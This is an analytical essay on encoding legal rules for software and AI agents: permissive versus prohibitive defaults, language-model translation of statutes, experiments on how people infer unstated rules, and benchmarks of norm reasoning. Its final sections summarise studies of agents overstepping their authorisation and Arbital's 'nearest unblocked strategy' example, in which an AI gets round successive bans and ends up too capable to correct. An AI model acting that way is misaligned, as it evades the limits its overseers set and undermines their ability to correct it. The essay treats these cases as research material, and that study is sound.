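Robots.txt can only specify whether a crawler may fetch a page. A site owner cannot use it to let a search engine index the page while forbidding an AI company to train a model on it. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences, to define a shared vocabulary for such uses and a way to attach it to web pages. The group missed its original target of August 2025, and its documents were still drafts at the start of 2026. Members disagreed about how to divide the uses, for example whether answers that a search engine generates count as search or AI.

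The drafts let a website allow a use, disallow it or state no preference. They treat a missing preference as neither permission nor prohibition, because whether the use is allowed then depends on the applicable law. Under the exception in Article 4, the use is permitted unless the rightholder has reserved their rights, while a country without such an exception may require the rightholder's consent.

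Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, has blocked AI crawlers on newly added sites unless the owner allows them. This is regimentation, since a blocked crawler does not receive the page, whereas robots.txt relies on the crawler's cooperation. It also reverses the web's permissive default for AI crawlers. Because the block takes no account of legal exceptions, it could shut out a researcher whom Article 3 permits to copy the page.

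In September 2025 Cloudflare added signals to robots.txt, with separate entries for search, AI training and the use of pages in AI answers. A missing entry neither grants nor restricts permission. For about 3.8 million domains whose owners had let Cloudflare manage the file, the company allowed search and disallowed training. Cloudflare states in the accompanying text that any restriction is an express reservation of rights under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive. But the directive requires the rightholder to have reserved the use, and many of these owners may never have looked at the setting. Some of them also host work by other people, such as photographers or guest authors, and it is unclear whether a setting chosen by Cloudflare can reserve rights on their behalf.

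## What goes wrong when legal texts are turned into rules?

A policy engine can apply a statute, such as the EU's exception for text and data mining, only after someone has written it in the engine's language. The coder, who may be a lawyer, a programmer or a language model, has to specify things that the statute leaves open, and so makes legal decisions, often without noticing.

### One clause about closing complaints

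An Australian industry code sets out how telecommunications companies should handle complaints. One clause allows a company to close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with clause (c), (d) or (e).

| Part of the clause | What the coder has to decide |
|---|---|
| The word "only" | Does the program need a rule that forbids closing complaints in all other cases? |
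| The customer's consent | Does a customer who says "OK, thanks" and hangs up consent? |
| The effect of consent | May the company then close the complaint, or must it? |
| The reference to other clauses | Which facts show that the company has complied with them? |
| Silence about other laws | Does a statute let the company close a complaint for some other reason? |

In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate parts of this code into defeasible deontic logic, the logic in which a lender's licence ranked above the ban on lending. They print one translation of the complaints clause that contains four permissions, one for each way of closing a complaint, and point out that it omits the prohibition on closing complaints in any other way. The omission does no harm under prohibitive closure, which forbids whatever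 the four permissions leave out. Under permissive closure, the company could close every complaint on the day it arrived.

Another translation, produced with an early version of the prompt, obliged the company to close a complaint once the customer had consented, which the clause does not require. The reference to other clauses caused a less visible error. The models wrote a suitable condition for compliance with clause (c), but did not use it when they translated clause (c) itself, so no rule could make the condition true. If the missing prohibition were restored, a company that had complied with clause (c) would still be forbidden to close the complaint.

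One of the prompt's own worked examples is debatable. It encodes a clause that keeps complaints confidential except as required to manage a complaint with the industry's ombudsman, or with the customer's consent. The example turns the first exception into an obligation to disclose and the second into a permission. The clause only lifts the ban in both cases, although another rule may oblige the company to answer the ombudsman.

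### What "may" can mean

Often "may" grants a permission, as in a university rule that students may live off campus from their second semester. It can also confer a legal power, the ability to change someone's legal position. In an example from *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026), the registrar may waive a course prerequisite in cases of documented hardship. Once the registrar grants a waiver, the student no longer has to take the earlier course.

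A coder who writes only a permission to waive a prerequisite leaves out the waiver's effect, so the program also needs a rule that ends the student's obligation when a waiver exists. If the program treats waiving as an ordinary act, permissive closure lets students waive their own prerequisites, because no rule forbids it. In law, a waiver that a student writes for herself has no effect, even if no rule forbids her to write it. Powers therefore need a separate default, under which nobody has a power unless a norm confers it.

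The sentence also leaves open whether the registrar has discretion to refuse a student who has documented her hardship. If the registrar has that discretion, the program should permit both granting and refusing the waiver. But "may" could mean only that the registrar is the official who must grant the waiver once the student brings the documents, and courts have read some statutory powers this way. Officials who issue German building permits likewise have to grant them once the legal requirements are met.

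Sometimes "may" expresses only a possibility, as in "fees may rise". People who label rules by hand also make mistakes with the word. Kaewsawee and colleagues changed 12 of the 87 "permission" labels in their own reference data. Ten became obligations, and two, for rules containing "may not", became prohibitions.

### Open lists and exceptions in other statutes

Section 36 of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 covers people who authorise others to infringe copyright. It lists three matters that a court must consider, such as whether the person took reasonable steps to prevent the infringement, and introduces them with the word "include". Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Encoding legislation* that such a list leaves room for other matters. A program that considers only the three listed matters will still return an answer when a case depends on a fourth, such as how much the person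 earned from the copying. Witt and colleagues suggest adding a note that a person has to interpret the provision, and using cautious names such as `potentialCopyrightInfringement`.

Section 43 of the Copyright Act, on copying for court proceedings and professional advice, refers to the Patents Act and the Trade Marks Act, under which patent and trade mark attorneys register. A coder who has only the Copyright Act can see from these references that something is missing. But other exceptions are in statutes that the general rule doesn't mention. Lawyers usually let the more specific of two laws prevail, so the coder has to search for laws that might override the one being coded. A program that lacks such an exception forbids too much under either closure.

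### No vehicles in the park

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids taking vehicles into a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, and he later called this open texture. Better drafting can reduce the uncertainty but can't remove it, because no author foresees every case.

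The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied with a case that the rule's words clearly cover. Suppose veterans want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but it is doubtful whether a rule against vehicles in the park should exclude it. Fuller concluded that we have to ask what a rule is for even when its words seem clear.

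Open texture causes trouble for both permissive and prohibitive closures because each depends on whether a norm covers the act. Suppose a park has two rules, "no vehicles" and "pedestrians may enter", and someone arrives on roller skates.

| Are skates a vehicle? | Is a skater a pedestrian? | Permissive closure | Prohibitive closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
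| No | No | **Allowed** | **Forbidden** |
| Yes | Yes | Norm conflict | Norm conflict |

The default matters only in the third row, and the coder has to answer both questions before knowing whether the skater belongs there. Prohibitive closure does not avoid the problem, because "pedestrian" has unclear borderline cases, just as "vehicle" does. If nobody records an answer, the program treats this uncertainty, which Alchourrón and Bulygin called a gap of recognition, as the absence of an applicable norm.

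### Road rules for automated cars

German law requires drivers to "generally" keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. In Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center describe how they encoded this and other motorway rules. Because nobody can list every exception that "generally" allows, they wrote two versions of the rule, one that is true only if the driver has certainly complied and one that is true only if the driver has certainly broken it.

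In their example, the first version exempts only vehicles in a convoy, while the second also exempts vehicles travelling at 10 metres per second or less. A car that follows too closely at 5 metres per second, outside a convoy, violates the first version but not the second, so the program can report that the case is uncertain. An agent that acts only when the first version is true applies a prohibitive default to uncertain cases, and one that avoids only what the second version catches applies a permissive default. In both designs, the program can still identify the uncertain cases that the word "vehicle" or "generally" would otherwise hide.

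Westhofen and colleagues identified over 160 relevant rules and encoded 111 of them. Most of the others define terms. The encoding needed more than 600 terms. The team was unable to fully define just under 60 of these, in about half the cases because the legal concept is vague. These terms affected so many rules that the team could completely formalise only 62% of the 111. They tested 26 rules in simulated traffic.

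Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) encoded the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, in defeasible deontic logic. The rules contain phrases such as "clear view" and "safely overtake", which a car can hardly follow without further interpretation. Working by hand, the coders defined the basic statements, identified obligations, prohibitions and permissions, put each rule into if-then form, and wrote the result in the logic.

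The fourth step is harder than it looks when exceptions overlap. Queensland forbids drivers to overtake unless they have a clear view and can do so safely. It also forbids overtaking on the left, except in certain cases, such as when the vehicle ahead is signalling and turning right. A simplified encoding, which is not Bhuiyan and colleagues' own, might be:

- r₁: ⇒O ¬Overtake
- r₂: ClearView, Safe ⇒P Overtake
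- r₃: OnLeft ⇒O ¬Overtake
- r₄: OnLeft, AheadTurningRight ⇒P Overtake
- r₂ > r₁, r₃ > r₂, r₄ > r₃

These rules give the right answers on a clear road, but they fail when the vehicle ahead is turning right and there is no room to pass safely on its left. Rule r₂ then no longer applies, while r₄ still does, and neither prohibition outranks r₄. The program therefore refutes the ban, and dangerous overtaking becomes weakly permitted. No ranking of these four rules gives the right answer in every case, so the coder has to repeat the safety and clear-view conditions in r₄, even though the exception for turning vehicles is about which side to pass on.

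*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) reports that Bhuiyan tested the Queensland encoding on simulated overtaking scenarios to check whether it correctly determined when overtaking was safe. Such a test can catch an error like the one in r₄ if somebody thinks of the relevant scenario, but it can't show that a court would share the researchers' interpretation of "safe". A later framework, in *Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers* (2024), is also meant to identify which rules and open-textured expressions need further interpretation.

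### Several coders, one statute

Witt and colleagues measured how much coders differ when encoding legislation. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together encoding Australian statutes, spent up to seven and a half hours a week encoding parts of the Copyright Act. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to infringement, including the one for research or study. In the second week they held a two-hour meeting to agree on basic statements, then separately encoded three other sections. The researchers compared the results before and after reconciling differences in naming and form.

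| Average overlap between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic statements, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Basic statements, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

The 0% overstates the disagreement, because two rules with the same meaning count as different if the coders chose different names. The figures after tidying are fairer, and by those most rules still differed in the second week. The coders encoded different sections each week, so the meeting may not explain all of the improvement. With only three coders, the exact percentages matter less than the kinds of disagreement.

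Some of these disagreements concerned the law. Copying counts as research or study only if it is "fair", and the Act lists five matters that "shall" be considered in deciding this. Two coders wrote these as obligations on whoever decides, and the third wrote them as plain statements. Two coders' rules, as printed, also omit one of the five matters, how much of the work someone copied. One coder used a single statement for "research or study" where another used eight. A court had considered research and study separately, so the single statement could hide a difference that matters in a case.

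*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, tried a stricter method with two groups of four students in Dhaka. When the researchers monitored the trained groups and matched their rules by meaning, the groups agreed on 97% of rules. Agreement fell to 37.5% when the groups worked unmonitored on other sections. The preprint presents its results as a significant improvement on Witt and colleagues' experiment. The unmonitored result is better evidence of what the method achieves, because the researchers' guidance may have increased agreement in the monitored work.

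Coders can also agree on an encoding that is wrong, as two groups could if both were trained on the preprint's own model encoding of section 31. The section defines copyright as the "exclusive right" to reproduce a work, and the encoding sensibly turns this into a permission for the owner and a prohibition for everyone else. As printed, however, the prohibition also covers a publisher who has the owner's licence. The section applies "unless the contrary intention appears", a standard drafting phrase that allows for the Act using a word differently elsewhere. The encoding instead makes copyright itself disappear when a contrary intention appears, which is almost certainly a misreading.

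### Language models as coders

Encoding legal texts by hand is slow, which is one reason to try language models. Horner and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder encodes four or five pages a day.

Kaewsawee and colleagues built PolicyKG, a system that uses a language model to turn an organisation's policies into automatic checks on its data. They ran it on five policy documents from the Asian Institute of Technology, totalling 81 pages and 1,663 sentences, and it found 443 rules. The model labels each rule as an obligation, permission or prohibition and rewrites it as a logical formula. A fixed procedure then converts the formula into SHACL, a W3C language for checking data. The model produced a valid formula for 351 rules. For the other 92, many of them long or compound sentences, the system converted the text directly into SHACL.

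| Type of rule | Number | Correctly labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 308 | 290 | 94.2% |
| Prohibition | 60 | 46 | 76.7% |
| Permission | 75 | 49 | 65.3% |
| **All** | **443** | **385** | **86.9%** |

The model labelled 22 of the 26 permissions it missed as obligations. If the rule that lets students live off campus were mislabelled this way, a system checking it would report every student who stays on campus as a violator. The opposite error, labelling an obligation as a permission, removes a duty without warning.

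The SHACL checks have a permissive default. They report a violation only if something obligatory is missing or something forbidden is present, and a permission produces at most an informational note. Permissions therefore matter mainly as exceptions, which PolicyKG records by marking that one rule overrides another. It recorded 12 of these overrides, but an ordinary SHACL checker does not act on them, so it would still report a violation for a student who lacks a prerequisite but has a waiver. Kaewsawee and colleagues leave a full treatment of exceptions to future work.

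The results depended heavily on the style of the documents. Kaewsawee and colleagues also tested the model on 200 lease clauses, and its F1 score for permissions fell from 0.784 on the university's policies to 0.038. The F1 score combines the share of permissions the model finds with the share of its "permission" labels that are right. Leases often say that a tenant "shall be entitled to" do something, and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation. The researchers expect to fix this by replacing the system's vocabulary file, but the current design uses that file only in the last stage, after the model has labelled the rule, so the labelling stage would have to change too.

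PolicyKG used Mistral 7B, a small open model, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well the best models of 2026 would do. A simple classifier that counts words did better on the university's rules, at 90.3%, but it had to be trained on rules that people had labelled.

Better labelling doesn't solve the whole problem. Horner and colleagues used larger models and gave them worked examples. In the final experiments every label was correct, but the best configurations fully reproduced only 36 of the 52 rules in the experts' encoding, or 69%. The comparison somewhat understates the models' performance. Some models wrote rules for customers who ask for urgent treatment, and these counted as errors because the experts had left them out, although the text supports them.

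Other projects try to make the model's decisions easier to check. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) has a model translate traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. Before writing any code, the model identifies who does what in the rule and adds facts that the text leaves implicit, for example, that a line marking prohibits crossing into the oncoming lane. It also writes a short explanation linking the rule to the code, so a reviewer can look for wrong assumptions in plain language instead of Prolog. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) also combines AI agents with human checks.

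### Does encoding expose defects in the text?

Supporters of encoding reply that many of these problems were already in the law. A sentence that three coders translate in three ways was unclear before they encoded it, and encoding makes the drafter aware of the ambiguity. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* lists reduced ambiguity among the claimed benefits of machine-readable law but does not test the claim.

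The other studies support part of this claim. Witt and colleagues' coders marked vague terms with an asterisk, and the researchers found an unclear reference to "the first-mentioned work" in the definition of copyright. Westhofen and colleagues listed terms they could not fully define. However, neither team reports sending its findings to a legislature and counting how many provisions improved as a result. Some vague terms are also not defects. Witt and colleagues note that drafters sometimes choose broad words so that a law can cover new technology and courts can apply it to new facts.

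Encoding can also hide a problem. Nothing in the resulting rules showed that the coder had a choice about merging research and study, or that the translation had omitted the prohibition on closing complaints. Witt and colleagues recall a much more damaging case, the Australian government's "robodebt" system for recovering welfare payments. The rules were in code, but legal errors in the system led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe. A class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

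Problems are more likely to be noticed when coders work separately and somebody compares the results. A single language model may not provide this check. PolicyKG produced identical output every time it ran with the same settings on the same machine, which helps an auditor trace a decision but does not show when a sentence has a second reading. A drafter would learn more by giving the text to two coders who cannot consult each other and treating each difference in meaning as a question about the law.

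## How do people and language models fill in what rules leave unsaid?

Anyone who encodes a statute or receives a short list of instructions has to decide whether actions the rules don't mention are allowed. Experiments show that people infer this default from the kind of rule they hear. They tend to assume that everything else is allowed after a list of prohibitions, and that everything else is forbidden after a list of permissions. Researchers have tested language models on many related skills, but apparently not on this one.

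### The rules of mice

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, taught people invented "rules of mice". One group learned that mice are permitted in the red barn and in the yellow barn. Another learned that mice are not permitted in either. Everyone then judged whether a mouse may enter the green barn, which no rule mentioned. People who had learned permissions inferred that it may not (prohibitive closure), while those who had learned prohibitions inferred that it may (permissive closure).

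The effect of permissions had looked weaker at first. Gaus and Nichols ran similar studies for their 2017 essay on moral learning. In the first two, with 114 and 49 participants, only the answers after prohibitions differed reliably from chance. After permissions, people were about as likely to choose either answer. A later study in the same essay, with 93 participants, found a large difference between the prohibition and permission groups.

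A third group in that study learned both permissions and prohibitions. Its answers differed from those of both other groups, but were much closer to the prohibition group's. *Unspoken Rules* reports the same tendency to assume that unmentioned actions are allowed when people learned one permission and one prohibition. A manager who lists the tools an assistant may use, then adds "and don't email clients", may therefore unintentionally suggest that unlisted tools are allowed too.

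Nichols and Gaus found that people were less inclined to infer permissive closure when the unmentioned act could do harm.

### Ratings from adults and children

*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 80 adults and added a condition with 40 more. Participants read about a farm with four barns, where an older mouse teaches the others from a rulebook that "has only two rules". The rules permitted, prohibited or, in the added condition, required visits to the red and yellow barns. Participants rated a visit to the green barn from 1 to 6 on three questions.

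| Rules learned | Is the visit permissible? | Is it forbidden? | Is it obligatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

The first two rows reproduce the earlier result with very little overlap between the groups. The average rating for "obligatory" was low in every condition, so no group's default extended to duties.

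Stegall and colleagues conclude from the last row that adults also infer permissive closure from obligations, but the evidence is mixed. The rating for "forbidden" was reliably below the midpoint of 3.5, but the rating for "permissible" was not reliably above it. The answers also had a standard deviation of 2.27, which is almost as large as a six-point scale allows, so most people must have answered near one end of the scale. If everyone had chosen 1 or 6, an average of 4.02 would mean that about 60% thought the visit permissible. An agent told "you must send the report to Alice and Bob" therefore shouldn't expect people to agree on whether it may also send the report to Carol.

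Children aged four to six heard the same story with simpler words, such as "okay" and "have to". Of the 34 who heard permissions, 23 said it was not okay for the mouse to enter the green barn, a majority that could just about be due to chance. Of the 35 who heard prohibitions, 25 said it was okay, and older children were more likely to say so. The children differed from adults mainly on obligations, with 23 of the 33 who heard them saying it was not okay to enter the green barn.

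The researchers reported these figures while they were still collecting data. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) appears to be the completed study, with 115 adults and 120 children. In it, children who learned prohibitions gave restrictive answers until the age of five, so permissive closure seems to develop later than prohibitive closure.

Stegall and colleagues offer two explanations for the children's caution about obligations. Young children tend to enforce norms strictly, and they often confuse what someone ought to do with what someone can do. The researchers add that adults in cultures with tight norms might also read obligations as limits, whereas American adults may assume they are free once they have done their duty. The experiments did not use samples chosen to test this cultural difference.

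### Why silence is informative

Nichols and Gaus explain the results with pedagogical sampling, a theory of how people learn from teachers. The learner assumes that the teacher knows the rules and has chosen the most informative examples. If a knowledgeable teacher lists only prohibitions and leaves out the green barn, the most likely reason is that it isn't prohibited. Some participants in the 2017 studies gave this reason. One wrote that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that".

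A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose a learner initially thinks the green barn is as likely to be allowed as forbidden, and expects the teacher to mention nine out of ten prohibitions. If the barn is forbidden, the teacher will leave it out with probability 0.1. If it is allowed, there is no prohibition to mention, so the probability of silence is 1. Bayes' rule then gives:

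Pr(allowed, given silence) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

Changing the assumptions gives the other cases.

| Case | Allowed, before hearing the list | Silence if allowed | Silence if forbidden | Allowed, after hearing the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions only | 50% | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Permissions only | 50% | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
| Both kinds, equally complete | 50% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
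| Both kinds, permissions less complete | 50% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Prohibitions only, harmful act | 20% | 1 | 0.1 | 71% |
| Prohibitions only, ban too obvious to state | 50% | 1 | 0.9 | 53% |

The third row shows that assuming a careful teacher isn't enough to explain the lean towards liberty, because silence about the green barn is equally surprising whether the barn is allowed or forbidden. People may start with a presumption of liberty, or they may think, as in the fourth row, that teachers list prohibitions more thoroughly than permissions. The second explanation is plausible because most people never list everything they allow.

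Harm can weaken the inference for two reasons. A harmful act is more likely to be forbidden in the first place, as in the fifth row, or it may be so obviously wrong that nobody would bother to forbid it, as in the last row. For example, a parent who tells a babysitter not to give the children sweets or let them watch films has not allowed her to leave them alone in the house.

The theory also predicts that the inference depends on how complete the list seems. Stegall and colleagues told their participants that the rulebook had only two rules, which makes the absence of a rule about the green barn much more informative. A user who gives an agent two instructions in passing hasn't said that they are the only ones, so listeners would probably draw weaker conclusions than the ratings of 1.93 and 5.74 suggest.

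### What a fixed closure discards

Suppose Karli has given only one instruction to the agent that manages her medical information. If she said, "You may tell my husband about my prescriptions", most people would assume that the agent should not tell her brother. If she said, "Don't tell my husband about my prescriptions", more people would think the agent could tell her brother, though the sensitivity of the information might make them hesitate. A program with prohibitive closure keeps the prescriptions from her brother in both cases, and a program with permissive closure tells him in both. Neither program uses the information conveyed by Karli's choice of a permission or a prohibition.

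People in the barn experiments inferred from a permission that other acts were prohibited, and from a prohibition that other acts were permitted. No single closure can reproduce both inferences. Olson and colleagues would choose the closure by the type of act, and they need one for people who have given no instructions. Once someone has given instructions on a subject, the experiments suggest that the choice should also depend on whether those instructions are permissions or prohibitions.

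A programmer could preserve this information by storing the original wording of each norm and choosing a separate default for each subject. A subject with only permissions would get prohibitive closure, and a subject with only prohibitions would get permissive closure, except for harmful acts. The program would need to know which acts belong to the same subject. Karli's permission about prescriptions is evidence about who else may hear of them, but hardly any evidence about whether the agent may order her groceries.

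The method also fails if an author uses a form out of habit. Many policy languages, including Cedar, deny by default, so a programmer who writes only permissions may just be following the language's rules. The form of an instruction is evidence about the author's intentions only when the author could have chosen a different one.

### How well do language models reason about norms?

An agent that runs on a language model could in principle infer the default from the wording, as people do, without a programmer choosing it. It would first have to handle permissions and prohibitions reliably. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) collects 6,232 tasks on American taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and housing law. Each task supplies the relevant rules and the facts of a case. The researchers asked eight general-purpose models to solve a subset of difficult cases, either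 by answering directly or by writing a Prolog program that computes the answer.

| Hard cases | Best score | Model | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of tax owed | 44.4% | o3 | Program |
| Baggage fee | 90.8% | o3 | Program, with examples |
| Claims about tax law | 70.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Direct answer |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | GPT-5.1 | Direct answer |
| Housing law | 46.8 | GPT-5.1 | Program, with examples |

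The last three scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers. No model was best throughout, and more reasoning effort did not consistently help. The subsets contain 28 to 80 cases each, so the margins of error are often more than 15 points either way. The models all date from 2025, and Dou and colleagues chose these cases for their difficulty, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models handle ordinary rules.

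Smaller tests show more basic errors. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that even the best models it tested in 2025 did not consistently infer that an obligatory act is permitted, and that they found negation, on which both closures rely, particularly hard.

Another test is a puzzle in which one must choose the cards that could reveal a violation. In an example from *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the rule is that if it is sunny, the guard must unlock the door. The right cards are "sunny" and "guard leaving", because only a guard who leaves the door locked on a sunny day breaks the rule. Three of nine open models chose correctly. Three others picked "sunny" and "guard unlocking the door", the two cards that repeat the words of the rule, although unlocking a door can't violate a duty to unlock it. The paper gives this as an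 example of an error, so the result doesn't show how often the models fail.

Wording can also mislead models about whether there is a norm at all. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that adding expressions of obligation, such as "must", made models more likely to judge that a sentence states an obligation. The models did better when the prompt included worked reasoning. PolicyKG's model made a similar mistake when it read "shall be entitled to" in leases as a duty. A model needs to be sensitive to wording to infer a default, but it has to respond to what the words mean in context.

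### Agents with a written policy

Agents do better when a policy tells them plainly whether to act. In one part of *DelegationBench* (2026), models from five families received a standing policy and a task, and could either act or ask for approval. Across 48 cases, each run five times, the models asked in 598 of the 600 trials (99.7%) in which the policy required it.

When the policy permitted them to act, the agents did the right thing in only 73.5% of trials. Most of the gap came from faulty tasks rather than excessive caution. Three templates required the agent to send a message without showing it the text, so asking was a sensible response. Without those templates, the gap shrank to 2 points, which could be chance. The result is reassuring about explicit policies, but the trials did not test how agents interpret a policy's silence.

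Trouble is more likely when the instruction only describes a task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) derives 14 kinds of pressure that can lead an agent to overstep, only two of them malicious, from 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what someone had asked it to do. The paper counts acting outside the assigned scope as harmful even if it does no further damage, such as when an agent adds a reaction to its own request for a code change. This is close to prohibitive closure. A user who would have welcomed the extra action might score the agent differently.

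### Following a stated default

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) comes closest to testing closure itself. It tests whether models can follow a closure stated in the prompt, mostly about facts rather than norms. In one scenario, a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval, and the model must decide whether it may go live.

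Each of 320 scenarios comes in three versions, which differ only in how to treat missing information:

- **Open world:** anything missing is unknown.
- **Closed world:** anything missing is false.
- **Local closed world:** missing information is false for listed properties and unknown for the rest.

In 192 scenarios, the correct answer depends on the version. The table's middle column gives the share of these in which a model got all three versions right. In a second test, the models had to approve, deny or ask for more information. The last column shows how often they asked even though the stated closure already justified a denial.

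| Model | All questions correct | All three versions correct | Asked instead of denying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 21.1% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 39.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 45.6% |

A program that always applied the same default would answer 70% of all questions correctly but would get none of the 192 sets entirely right. Llama 4 Scout's overall score was barely higher. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score suggests that the questions are clear and that the other models' errors come from the models rather than from the questions. The benchmark did not include models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

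Local closure caused the most trouble. Mistral Medium and both DeepSeek models always correctly left unlisted properties unknown, but they correctly treated missing information about listed properties as false only 50% to 62% of the time. A designer who wants prohibitive closure for sensitive acts and something looser elsewhere needs this kind of selective reasoning. The errors in the second test were fairly safe, since an agent that asks has not yet acted, but an agent running overnight would have nobody to answer it.

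Changing the list of properties during a conversation caused further errors. Belardinelli and colleagues first declared every property complete, then shortened the list. In half of the conversations, the shorter list still covered the property in question, so the answer should have stayed "false". Llama 4 Scout switched to "unknown" in 97% of these cases and Mistral Small in 79%, compared with 4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An administrator who narrows a default for one kind of act could therefore weaken it for other kinds.

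### The barn test for language models

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study, tests whether a language model infers a closure from the form of its instructions. ClosureBench states the closure in the prompt. One prompt in *OverAct* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use more tools than a request calls for, comes closer because it gives the agent a list of permitted tools. But it also says that the agent "may ONLY use" these tools and must not call any others, so the agent has nothing to infer.

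Removing "only" and the sentence about other tools would turn this into the barn experiment. One group of agents would read that they may use the search and calendar tools, another that they must not, and all would have a third tool that the instructions don't mention. Researchers could compare how often each group uses the third tool. They could also add a group with both kinds of rule, and make the third tool harmless in some trials and destructive in others. They would need a new story and new tasks, because the story about the mice may be in a model's training data. If agents used the third tool equally often after permissions and prohibitions, their default would not depend on which kind of rule they were given, and an author who relied on that difference would have to state the default explicitly.

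## Which default suits an agent in situations nobody foresaw?

Running the barn experiment on language models would show which default they infer from their instructions, but not whether that default is good. For people, the main argument for a permissive default, made by Gaus and Nichols, is that it leaves an open society free to explore new circumstances.

The argument depends on what people can know in advance. When children first rode skateboards on pavements, hardly any town had a rule about it. Under prohibitive closure, they would have needed permission from people who had never seen a skateboard and could only guess how dangerous it was. Under permissive closure, they could ride without asking, and towns later banned skateboards in some places and built parks for them in others. People can discover that a permission was a mistake by seeing the injuries that follow, but a mistaken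 ban on an untried act prevents them from getting the evidence that would show it was wrong.

Much of this does not apply to software. The children mostly risked hurting themselves, only a few tried it at first, and the towns had years to respond. An agent usually risks other people's money or data. If ten thousand copies discover the same trick on the same afternoon, they may do the harm before anyone has written a rule.

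### Close substitutes for forbidden acts

An agent that searches for the best route to a goal creates a further problem for permissive closure. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI safety, describes an agent that ranks plan X highest. Its programmers add a penalty meant to exclude X and everything like it. The agent may then choose the plan most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

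Suppose the delivery robot's software always picks the fastest way across town. The road takes 10 minutes, the cycle lane 11, the tram tracks 12 and the pavement 25. If the owner forbids the road, the robot takes the cycle lane, and if she forbids that too, it takes the tram tracks. Each ban adds a minute to the trip and puts the robot on another route she would also have forbidden.

In Arbital's example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, it turns to cocaine, and when they penalise every known drug, it looks for a new one. After further bans, it plans a separate machine to administer the drug, then plans to pay humans to do so, then to advertise heroin to volunteers. After the last ban, it behaves well for a while. By the time it finds a way to alter brains directly, it is too capable for the programmers to edit it against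 its will.

The argument applies only if the agent searches for anything that serves its goal, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the close substitutes, and the programmers can't define exactly what they value. Delivering parcels in a city meets all three conditions. Noughts and crosses fails the second, because a programmer can check every square. Chess is too complicated for that, but it fails the third, because winning is exactly defined and so programmers don't have to keep correcting the program's criteria for a good move.

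Arbital concludes that an AI should choose among approved kinds of strategy, which is prohibitive closure, instead of among all conceivable strategies minus a list of bad ones. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that a system which maximises one thing, with improvised penalties for bad solutions, looks doomed. But he takes this as a reason to expect sensible people to build a different kind of system.

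Today's agents fit neither picture neatly. Unlike a maximiser with a penalty term, a language model can understand why someone forbade a download program and refrain from writing a script that does the same job. But training rewards these models for completing tasks, so some pressure towards close substitutes remains. Prohibitive closure doesn't remove that pressure either. An agent permitted to "contact customers about their orders" can look for the most profitable message that still fits those words, though a narrowly written permission limits how far that search can go.

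### Approving effects instead of acts

In *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed a whitelist of effects. He starts with a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. Nobody can list everything the robot might damage, so Turner lists a few changes it may cause and penalises all others.

The agent divides its surroundings into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one is. Suppose it gives an object a 95% probability of being a vase and, after its next move, a 95% probability of being a heap of shards. About 90 percentage points have moved from "vase" to "shards". If that change is not on the whitelist, the agent receives a penalty proportional to the probability that moved. The whitelist lists a change and its reverse separately, so a designer can approve mending vases without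 approving breaking them.

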